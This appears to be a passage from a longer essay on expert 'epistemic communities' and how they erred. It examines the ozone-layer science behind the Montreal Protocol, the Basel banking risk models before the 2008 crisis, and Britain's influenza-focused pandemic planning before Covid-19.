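Haas's community included atmospheric chemists at universities and NASA, staff of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in Nairobi, and officials at the EPA and the State Department. Its members shared a theory about what CFCs did to the ozone layer, judged claims by measurements and computer models, and wanted governments to cut emissions. Some also firmly regarded their opponents as outsiders. A scientist who worked with an environmental group told Haas that they were "Martians". Haas attributed the tension between the two sides to the opponents' inability to grasp the complexities of the research, an explanation the community would probably have given too.

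According to Haas, the members' methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which decisions passed. They could do the latter because they had members in the State Department, which ran the American side of the negotiations, the EPA, which had the legal power to regulate, and UNEP, which convened the talks. The community could therefore brief a minister, draft the proposal the minister was considering, and organise the meeting that would discuss it. Haas thought its influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mattered most, because those two then changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide.

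The community also changed what governments read. In 1984 NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began an international assessment with UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the European Commission and others. Robert Watson, a NASA chemist, led it. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, later told the US Senate that an agreed body of data and analysis was a precondition for any political solution. He based this claim on his own experience (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*), and it is believable, because European and American officials could hardly go on citing separate national studies when their own scientists had written a joint one. But any mistake in a joint study would also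 reach every government.

### The hole that the models missed

The models of the early 1980s predicted slow and fairly small losses of ozone, and the predicted loss changed each time they were refined. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the eventual global loss would be about 16 per cent, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. According to Benedick, the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions, and thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes.

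The models were fairly detailed. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of these. But the models dealt almost entirely with reactions between gases. This is a reasonable approximation in most of the stratosphere, because other reactions soon lock the chlorine into hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, two stable compounds that do not attack ozone.

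In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica. The air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, many of them partly ice. The two stable compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release molecular chlorine: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. Much of the nitric acid stays in the particles, leaving less nitrogen in the air to help bind the chlorine again. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules, and ozone destruction begins abruptly. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so step 4 above is slow, but pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules can combine and release their chlorine in sunlight instead. Within weeks, most of the ozone at some altitudes is gone.

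Ground instruments detected the Antarctic ozone loss before any theory predicted it. In 1981 British, Japanese and other teams in Antarctica recorded ozone levels about 20 per cent below normal, but none published the readings that year or asked the other teams whether they had seen the same. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported the seasonal loss in 1984 but did not realise how important it was. Andersen and colleagues add that the scientists most involved in ozone policy were not following the Antarctic reports closely, because they had not expected anything to happen there.

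In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay, where the Survey had been keeping records since the 1950s. Spring levels had fallen about 40 per cent below those of the 1960s. The group had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed so hard to believe.

Benedick says that American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the range the models predicted. This famous story may be oversimplified, since Andersen and colleagues write that instruments on NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite did register low ozone in 1982, even if nobody had recognised what the readings meant. Either way, scientists were using the models' predictions to decide which measurements to believe, which can allow a shared blind spot to last a long time.

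Farman blamed CFCs at once, which went beyond his evidence. Other scientists suggested that changes in the winds had brought up ozone-poor air, or that the sun's activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon, a chemist at NOAA, and several colleagues attributed the loss to reactions on cloud particles. These explanations implied different conditions inside the hole, and in August and September 1987 a large expedition flew a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 into it. Chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the existing measurements, concluded that CFCs and related bromine compounds were responsible for the hole. It also found small but significant ozone losses between 1969 and 1986 over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

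The community had therefore replaced a central part of its theory in less than three years, which is fast for any field. It had the advantage that the hole came back every spring, so scientists could observe it again. The people who first reported the hole also used different instruments from the satellite teams and did not need the modellers for their results. They relied on government money, however. According to Benedick, Britain stopped financing the Antarctic ozone work in 1985 for political reasons, and the American chemical manufacturers' association filled the gap.

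The episode is a weaker test of the community's honesty than it first appears. Haas expected members to withdraw from a debate if anomalies undermined their beliefs, but this anomaly strengthened the case for regulating CFCs, so scientists who wanted controls had no reason to resist it. A harder test would have been a finding that the stratosphere could tolerate far more chlorine than the models predicted.

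### Montreal and London

Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and the ozone hole played no official part in most of them. Most scientists still regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes, so the negotiators worked from models that failed to reproduce it. The Protocol froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below from 1998. It also froze consumption of three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

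The European Community was the main opponent, and Benedick recalls that company executives often served on official delegations. His team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC producer. European governments had access to much the same science as Washington and had helped to pay for the joint assessment, so scientific agreement was evidently not enough to persuade a government. Procedure helped a little, because the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' committee drew up the Community's position, and Haas notes that this smaller group could support tighter controls when Britain was not a member.

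The American position also nearly collapsed. Late in the talks, some Reagan administration officials tried to reverse it and dismiss Benedick. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed them, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argued instead that the policy depended on how officials and scientists acting as "knowledge brokers" selected and framed the facts, not on the facts alone. In Litfin's view, the ozone hole made a cautious framing persuasive even though the negotiators had agreed not to consider it. One of the brokers' most effective moves was to talk about how much chlorine the atmosphere contained instead of how much ozone a model predicted it would lose.

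This helped because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC and loses 1 per cent of it a year, while factories release 6 units a year. The stock grows by 5 units in a year. If governments halve the releases, it still grows by 2 units. It stops growing only when releases fall to 1 unit, a cut of 83 per cent. People can therefore see without a model of ozone chemistry that halving emissions of such a long-lived gas will not stop it from building up.

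After the Trends Panel reported, the same approach produced a target. Chlorine in the stratosphere had risen from a natural level of about 0.6 parts per billion to three parts per billion, and the hole had apparently opened once chlorine passed two. Holding chlorine steady would have made the hole permanent. To close it, governments had to bring the level back to two, which meant eliminating CFCs.

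The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in June 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. They also added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the list and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1992 they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996. The way the problem was framed mattered, and I think Litfin was right that the evidence alone did not dictate that framing. But it was also a good framing, because it led to the right answer when the models did not.

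### DuPont and the substitutes

In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on the growth of CFC emissions, which split a previously united industry, and in March 1988 it accepted a complete phase-out. Haas counts DuPont among the community's converts. The political scientist Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that DuPont's decisions were themselves political events and that companies, by deciding which technologies to develop, determined what governments thought possible.

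CFCs were a minor business for DuPont, with below-average margins and only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. The company also had more money for research than most competitors. It spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and spent more than $75 million over 1988 and 1989. Many observers suspected that it wanted regulation to create a market it could lead. The Trends Panel had not prescribed any policy, and most industries that used CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the 1987 terms.

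The timing fits Haas's account better. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel reported on 15 March, and before the end of the month the company had endorsed a phase-out. No new substitute had appeared in those three weeks, and the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the main candidate for refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. DuPont's managers said that the science had changed their minds. Companies often make such claims, but the dates support this one. The low cost of giving up CFCs probably explains why DuPont acted on the panel's report when others did not.

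Falkner has the better explanation for what came next, the period he mainly studied. Every industry faced the same treaty and the same science, but some changed much faster than others. Electronics firms had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, then found other cleaning methods or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration and air conditioning firms, which worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a replacement, used more ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 than in 1985. Progress in the faster industries then let governments set earlier deadlines. Litfin, whom Falkner quotes on this point, named the unprecedented ozone losses and the rapid progress with alternatives as the two main causes of the treaty's revisions.

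Benedick credits science most, but also Reagan, Congress and the market. He says his delegation had a rule against exaggerating the scientific case, to avoid giving opponents anything to use against it. He belonged to the network that Haas describes, so his account cannot independently confirm Haas's. His admission that the theory was still unproven in 1987 is more useful, because it did not make his side look more certain. The signatories accepted the scientists' view of the risk and decided that waiting for proof was too dangerous.

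### The assessment panels

The Protocol required its members to review the controls in light of new information. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, organised four panels to advise them on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels later merged. Andersen and colleagues report that the panels accepted only qualified experts and published their findings without political censorship. This is institutionalisation in Haas's sense, and it went beyond giving the experts jobs by obliging them to revisit their advice every few years.

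Benedick thought that scientific advice was more credible when it came from a large and diverse group. In the 1980s, governments had received their climate assessments from what he called a small group of "largely self-selected scientists". While preparing for Montreal, he recommended a formal international body for climate like the one for ozone. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules supported the proposal because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups feared it for the same reason. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The International AI Safety Report is a comparable exercise.

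Tolba also invited industry and military experts onto the technology panel, particularly from organisations that had pledged to give up the chemicals. These experts knew which replacements worked. In 1989 the panel concluded that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000, and in 1991 that they could eliminate virtually all consumption between 1995 and 1997. The panel could hardly have made such forecasts, or convinced industry of them, without people who ran factories.

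The same people could also slow a phase-out. In 1995 the panel considered an earlier end to HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. It found a 2015 deadline technically feasible but too expensive, because existing equipment would last well beyond that date. Governments chose 2020, with ten more years to service old machines. Environmental groups complained that the decision reflected industry's needs. Falkner notes that panel members were supposed to act as technical experts and could not simply impose their employers' interests, but deciding what is too expensive is only partly a technical judgement.

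### Substitutes that warm the climate

The chemical industry's longer-term substitute was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do almost no harm to ozone, but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975, and the treaty has on balance reduced global warming. But a large and growing use of HFCs would have undone part of that benefit.

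Producers went ahead with HFCs in the late 1980s despite concerns about their effect on the climate. Falkner writes that officials in North America and Europe wanted replacements on the market quickly and largely ignored warnings that HFCs might themselves need regulating one day. The experts had defined the problem as ozone loss, and by that measure HFCs were an excellent solution.

The most successful challenge came from outside the community. Refrigerators can also run on hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, an existing technology that manufacturers had rejected. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten trial refrigerators without CFCs. The big German manufacturers campaigned against the design but later adopted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept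 them out of the United States, where the industry had already chosen HFCs.

Governments later used the ozone treaty to deal with HFCs as well. Andersen and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and his colleagues with motivating the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries are phasing down HFCs. According to a recent WMO bulletin, 164 parties had ratified it. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The correction took more than twenty-five years from the first decisions to invest in HFCs, far longer than the correction of the ozone models. No sudden observation forced a change, and by then companies had built factories.

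### The recovery so far

Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the scientific panel, in its 2022 assessment, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

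Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

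Some emissions continue, partly because the treaty largely exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from this source, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Scientists may also find such a delay harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Farman's group found the hole because scientists had kept measuring ozone at Halley Bay for almost thirty years, even though the readings were unremarkable for most of that time.

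## Bank supervisors and the risk models that failed in 2008

In the twenty years before the 2008 financial crisis, many countries adopted common banking rules that increasingly let large banks measure their own risks with statistical models. The rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors who meet at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. Like the early ozone models, the banks' models worked tolerably well in ordinary conditions and failed in conditions that their builders had left out. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues described this flaw to the Committee in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), three years before the Committee finished the rules that relied most on such models.

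### A club in Basel

In 1974 the German bank Bankhaus Herstatt collapsed, seriously threatening the American banking system. According to *International Financial Reform* (2024), neither German nor American regulators could deal with such a danger at the time. The central banks of the Group of Ten, the leading industrial economies, responded by setting up the Basel Committee to coordinate the work of national supervisors.

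The Committee had no legal power over anyone, yet countries without a seat on it copied its standards, often to reassure foreigners. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) gives the example of Iran, which adopted international standards to help its banks reconnect with foreign lenders. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, found that South Korea and Taiwan adopted the first Basel accord mainly because their regulators feared that foreign markets would close to banks that did not comply. Governments could therefore adopt the rules without believing the theory behind them, so a mistake in the rules could spread to countries that did not share the belief that had caused it.

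It is debatable whether the supervisors were an epistemic community. Haas included a study of them in the 1992 collection that launched the theory, but as a contrasting case. In that study, *Between power and purpose*, Ethan Kapstein wrote that central bankers in the early 1980s agreed that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but did not at first agree on what to do about it. He attributed their eventual agreement on a single standard to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. The supervisors were also officials with institutions to protect, which in Haas's scheme distinguishes a bureaucracy from an epistemic community.

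Zieliński, in *Central bankers as epistemic community?*, cites the opposite view, that central bankers have all four features in Haas's definition. Both views may be right about different periods. By around 2000, many supervisors, bank risk managers and economists thought that one could estimate risk from past data and that the bank holding an asset was best placed to estimate its risk. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, called this trust in banks' own estimates the conventional wisdom. These people shared a causal belief and a test of validity, so Haas's definition fits the makers of the second Basel accord better than it fits those of the first.

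### From fixed weights to the banks' own models

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first accord, Basel I (1988), required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 per cent and most mortgages 50 per cent. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

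These weights were crude because a bank needed the same $8 million whether the company was sound or nearly bankrupt. This gave the bank a reason to prefer the riskier borrower, who paid more interest. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, noted that critics also objected that the accord covered only credit risk, the danger that a borrower fails to repay.

In 1996 the Committee added market risk, the danger that the bonds, shares and currencies a bank trades will fall in price, to its capital rules. Banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for this risk, if their supervisors approved. Basel II, which the Committee issued in June 2004, extended the approach to credit risk. Simpler banks would use ratings from credit rating agencies. More advanced banks would make their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default and put them into the Committee's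 formula.

This change made sense because banks knew their borrowers better than any official did, and fixed rules go out of date. But supervisors still had to check the models. Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that banks had hired teams of highly trained statisticians, and doubted that poorer countries could train people to evaluate the results.

### Value at risk

The market risk models calculated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. For example, a bank might hold a $1 billion portfolio whose daily returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1 per cent ($10 million). If returns follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), they fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below average on only one day in a hundred. The 99 per cent one-day value at risk is therefore 2.33 × $10 million, or about $23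 million.

The 1996 rules required a ten-day figure. Most banks got it by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which gives about $74 million in this example. The Committee then multiplied the result by at least three, so the bank needed about $221 million of capital. The Committee clearly did not fully trust the models, but the multiplier only scaled up their output. If a few calm years halved the measured volatility, the capital requirement also halved.

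The rules required at least one year of past data, and Daníelsson and colleagues noted that in practice banks used no more than that. Suppose volatility has been 1 per cent for a year and then doubles. The true value at risk rises to about $47 million, and the bank will lose more than $23 million on roughly one day in eight instead of one in a hundred. After 25 trading days at the new level, a model that weights the past 250 days equally still estimates volatility at 1.14 per cent and value at risk at about $27 million.

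Value at risk also doesn't show how bad the worst days could be. As the same critics observed, a value at risk of $1 million is compatible with a maximum loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. The measure can even make diversification appear to increase risk. If two unrelated bonds worth $100 each have a 0.9 per cent chance each of becoming worthless, either bond alone has a 99 per cent value at risk of zero, because a loss is less likely than one in a hundred. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1.8 per cent, so together they have a value at risk of $100. A bank could exploit the measure by moving its risk into rare, enormous losses that value at risk did not capture.

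In August 2007, as the market for American mortgage securities broke down, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Even one such day would be practically impossible in the history of the universe if moves followed a bell curve, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

### When every bank uses the same model

These errors would matter less if banks made different ones. But suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same securities, use the same model, and have only enough capital to cover a value at risk of $23 million.

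1. Volatility doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, and once the models register this, each bank's value at risk rises to about $47 million.
2. To get back under its limit, each bank has to sell half of its holding. Together they try to sell $5 billion.
3. The usual buyers are other banks, which are selling too. Prices fall steeply, and this raises measured volatility again, say to 2.5 per cent.
4. Each bank can now hold only $400 million, so together they have to sell another $1 billion.

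The danger comes from banks doing together what is prudent for each of them, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

In their 2001 response, Daníelsson and colleagues' central argument was that the models treated market risk like the weather, which does not change because someone has forecast it. But market volatility comes largely from what traders do, and traders act on their forecasts. Their actions more or less cancel out in quiet times, but in a crisis, traders with similar models do similar things.

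They gave two examples. In 1998 many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and when they all tried to get out in October, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. In the stock market crash of 1987, many investors had relied on selling futures as prices fell, and the futures market stopped working properly when they all tried to sell.

Both examples show that similar strategies can deepen a fall, but not that regulation makes strategies more similar. To support that claim, the critics relied on simulations of an economy with and without value-at-risk rules. Under the rules, the bolder investors who would normally buy in a falling market could buy less, and shocks had larger and longer-lasting effects on prices. A simulation is weaker evidence than a crash, but much better evidence was not available because no country had yet tried Basel II.

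### The warnings of 2001 and 2005

The response welcomed some of the Committee's aims, including capital requirements that reflected risk more closely. It also warned that Basel II would make banks lend too much in booms and too little in recessions, because borrowers look safest just before a downturn. It urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late". The Committee revised many details over the next three years but kept its reliance on banks' own estimates. Danielsson (2003) repeated that the rules might increase risk for individual banks and the whole system. Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, again raised the concern about booms and recessions shortly before the rules were due to take effect.

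A more prominent warning came from Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In August 2005 he spoke at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, held that year as a tribute to Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that under some conditions economies might be more exposed to turmoil from the financial sector than in the past. He said that people who managed other people's money had incentives to take too much risk, and he suggested ways to reduce those incentives. He also warned that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another, as happened in 2007 and 2008.

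Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, that new financial instruments let institutions spread their risks and so made the whole system more resilient. He noted that output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and that heavy falls in share prices between 2001 and 2003 had not cut off credit. He also pointed out that the rich country with the worst financial troubles was Japan, which had kept the older, bank-based system that Rajan thought safer. Kohn expected employers to prevent reckless pay schemes because they were in business for the long term.

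These were serious arguments, and Kohn conceded that people might think the economy more stable than it was. But most of his evidence came from a calm period, so it had the same weakness as a value-at-risk estimate based on a calm year. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was harsher, calling the premise of Rajan's paper slightly Luddite. In *Last laugh for the luddite*, Chu later compared Rajan's paper to what Andy Haldane of the Bank of England wrote about the financial system after the crisis.

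The two sides knew each other. Rajan thanked both Kohn and Hyun Song Shin, one of the seven signatories of the 2001 response, in the paper's acknowledgements. Like the rival nuclear strategists, the dissenters had good credentials and access to the people in charge, but they lacked comparable political support.

### Why the IMF missed the crisis

Rajan's own institution, the IMF, put his speech on its website but did not follow it up. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined why. The office, which operates independently of the Fund's management, studied the advice the Fund gave from 2004 to 2007. Its team read internal and published documents, interviewed staff and officials, and held focus groups and workshops. They assessed whether the Fund had noticed the growing risks and told its members about them, not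 whether it had predicted the crisis.

As late as April 2007, the International Monetary Fund's main message was optimistic. It had praised the United States for light regulation and advised other countries to move in the same direction. It told Canada that its conservative banks earned less than American ones, and Germany that its banks needed to innovate more. Iceland's banks grew from about 100 per cent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent, but the Fund's 2007 report called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". The Fund's belief in light regulation and financial innovation was therefore shaping its advice to governments that had not shared that belief.

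The IMF Independent Evaluation Office named groupthink among the main causes of the IMF's failure to warn clearly of the crisis, meaning that a cohesive, homogeneous group tends to keep to one way of thinking and not question its premises. The staff were mostly macroeconomists, who believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Their favourite models included only rudimentary versions of banks and asset markets. Cross had argued that cohesion strengthens an expert group, but at the IMF it made a mistake harder to notice.

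The evaluation also suggested "intellectual capture". The staff were sometimes in awe of the American and British authorities, who had better data and many highly qualified economists, and hesitated to challenge them. Several senior staff members felt that strong dissent could ruin a career. The Fund had ignored or misread much of the data it had, so missing data was not a core reason for its failure. Overt political pressure was not a core reason either, although many staff members censored themselves when they wrote about the most powerful countries.

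Hindsight probably affected these findings, since people who have lived through a disaster may remember more doubts than they expressed. The evaluators also admitted that their ranking of the causes was subjective. They treated agreement between independent sources as confirmation and discarded unusual views that they could not corroborate, which is a slightly awkward way to study groupthink. Their advisory group included William White, a former chief economist of the BIS whose own warnings had gone unheeded. But documents from the time support the main finding. In the spring of 2005 a member of the Fund's board called the situation "the calm before the storm", but the published message did not change.

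### Beliefs or interests?

Basel II itself can't have caused much of the crisis in the United States, because it was barely in force there. The American rule took effect only in April 2008, and banks then had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones before they could rely on the new ones. European banks began earlier, but only in 2007 and 2008. *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril* (Cornford, 2008) described the introduction as drawn-out and uneven. Most American banks entered the crisis under Basel I, whose crude risk weights had encouraged them to move loans off their books.

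Banks relied on models before Basel II, however, and had used them for their trading since the 1996 amendment. In August 2004 the American securities regulator exempted the five largest investment banks from its usual capital rule and let them use their own models instead. Three of the five, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, collapsed or had to find a buyer in 2008. The case against the models is therefore stronger than the case against the text of Basel II.

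A deeper objection is that the rules may have reflected what banks wanted more than what experts believed. Goodhart, in *Architects of Stability?*, asked whether the interests of large banks had driven both accords, and how far banks had "captured" the regulators. Banks stood to gain from choosing their own risk models. Daníelsson and colleagues reported that the common models could give risk estimates that differed by a factor of about five, so the choice gave a bank considerable influence over its own capital requirement. Rajan's argument was also about incentives. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has little reason to look for a loss that might come in ten years.

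The IMF's experience suggests that interests were only part of the explanation. Its economists made much the same mistake, even though they did not earn bankers' bonuses or answer to bank shareholders, and the evaluators heard of no overt pressure on them to soften their reports on the United States. Interests and beliefs probably reinforced each other. Banks benefited from the theory that they measured risk best, so they had a reason to promote it, and many officials with nothing to gain from it sincerely believed it.

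### Rules for the whole system

After 2008, the prevailing focus moved from the soundness of each bank to the stability of the financial system, an approach economists call macroprudential. The Basel Committee agreed on Basel III in 2010. It included a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights, so a mistaken model cannot lower the requirement. It also called for banks to hold more assets that are easy to sell, and let supervisors demand extra capital during booms that banks could draw on in a downturn.

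The Committee also changed its treatment of market risk. In 2009 it required banks to add a value at risk calculated from a year of severe stress. It later replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days. For the $1 billion portfolio above, expected shortfall is also about $23 million if returns follow the bell curve, but much higher if the worst days are far worse than the curve implies. In 2001 the critics had asked for a measure that reflects the size of the worst losses in this way.

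Many of the people behind the change had held their views before the crisis, which gave them influence that their arguments alone had not. Economists at the BIS, in the same city as the Committee, had worked on the macroprudential approach for years. Claudio Borio and two colleagues contributed to a 2001 BIS volume on the subject, and Borio and White gave related warnings at Jackson Hole in 2003, two years before Rajan. Charles Goodhart and Shin, who had both signed the 2001 response, helped write an influential set of reform proposals in 2009, and Shin became the economic adviser of the BIS in 2014.

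The institutions changed less than the ideas did. Governments turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board in 2009, but Institutional Investor's *Higher Authorities* pointed out that it had no statutory authority and could only try to persuade national governments. The Basel Committee admitted new members that year, including Brazil, China, India and South Korea, though most countries that follow its standards still have no seat.

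## British pandemic advisers who planned for influenza

In 2019 Britain had a national pandemic strategy, several expert committees on infectious disease and a reputation as one of the best-prepared countries in the world. When Covid-19 arrived early the next year, the government dropped the strategy almost immediately. Hallett (2024), a former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry can compel people to testify and hand over documents, so her report shows in unusual detail how a government and its experts came to make the same mistake.

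### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, kept a classified assessment of the dangers facing the country. From 2005 it consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. For each kind of danger, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of events for departments to plan against. They wrote only two for human infectious disease. The 2019 edition made these assumptions:

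| | Pandemic influenza | Any other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 820,000 | 200 |
| **Other casualties** | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| **Effect of countermeasures** | Left out of the scenario | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The figures for other new diseases came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the health department that a similar event was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, so planners received a scenario in which a new disease would stay small.

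British planning had not covered a disease like Covid-19, which was caused by a coronavirus, as SARS was, but spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023, official figures showed over 225,000 British deaths involving the disease.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have made their own assessments. Scottish officials used the UK assessment but replaced its population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK version, Northern Ireland followed the same approach, and all three adopted the UK's influenza strategy. All four governments therefore relied on the same analysis, so their agreement was not evidence that it was right.

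### A plan to cope with the deaths

The health department published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in 2011 and never updated it. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

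The strategy's main premise was that nobody could keep a new pandemic virus out of the country or stop it from spreading. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. The strategy did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to shrink the epidemic.

The premise that a virus would infect half the population whatever the government did also gave Britain little reason to pay for a system to test and trace millions of people. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned for a few hundred cases. Without a larger system, a government can't find and isolate most infected people, so if it decides to stop the spread after all, it has to keep nearly everyone at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that Britain had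 no guidelines for when to begin a lockdown and no clear expectations of what one would achieve.

Nobody had worked out what a lockdown would cost. George Osborne, the chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that the Treasury had not planned for the whole population staying at home for months, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had. The British economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

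The influenza scenario was deadlier than Covid-19, so the planners had not underestimated how many people a pandemic could kill. They had prepared to manage a very high death toll, but the ministers who faced one decided to try to prevent it. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that the planners' "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. The figures support him, although he had an obvious interest in blaming the document, since he had been responsible for it for eighteen months without changing it.

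### What earlier outbreaks could have taught

Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, but officials studied the outbreak. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled the disease elsewhere, even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the public health laboratories, had already called for more local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. SARS was easier to trace than Covid-19 because few people had it without symptoms. Its lessons would not have transferred perfectly, but Britain could have used the extra laboratories and contact tracers against either disease.

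The influenza pandemic of 2009 was mild, and Hallett thinks it lulled the British governments into a false sense of security.

In 2015 South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. British officials discussed South Korea's response in February 2016 during Exercise Alice, a simulated outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department didn't assign the actions to anyone, and it never completed the briefing paper or the comparison. Later that year it paused its research on East Asian quarantine methods to make room for other work.

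South Korea and Taiwan used what they had learned to test people and isolate cases quickly in early 2020. Hallett thought one of the most striking differences from Britain was that East Asian officials had believed they could halt a virus if they had the right infrastructure. Their causal beliefs therefore differed from those of the British planners, and they had recent experience to support them. The briefing paper, had it been written, would have presented this rival view to the British government four years before the pandemic.

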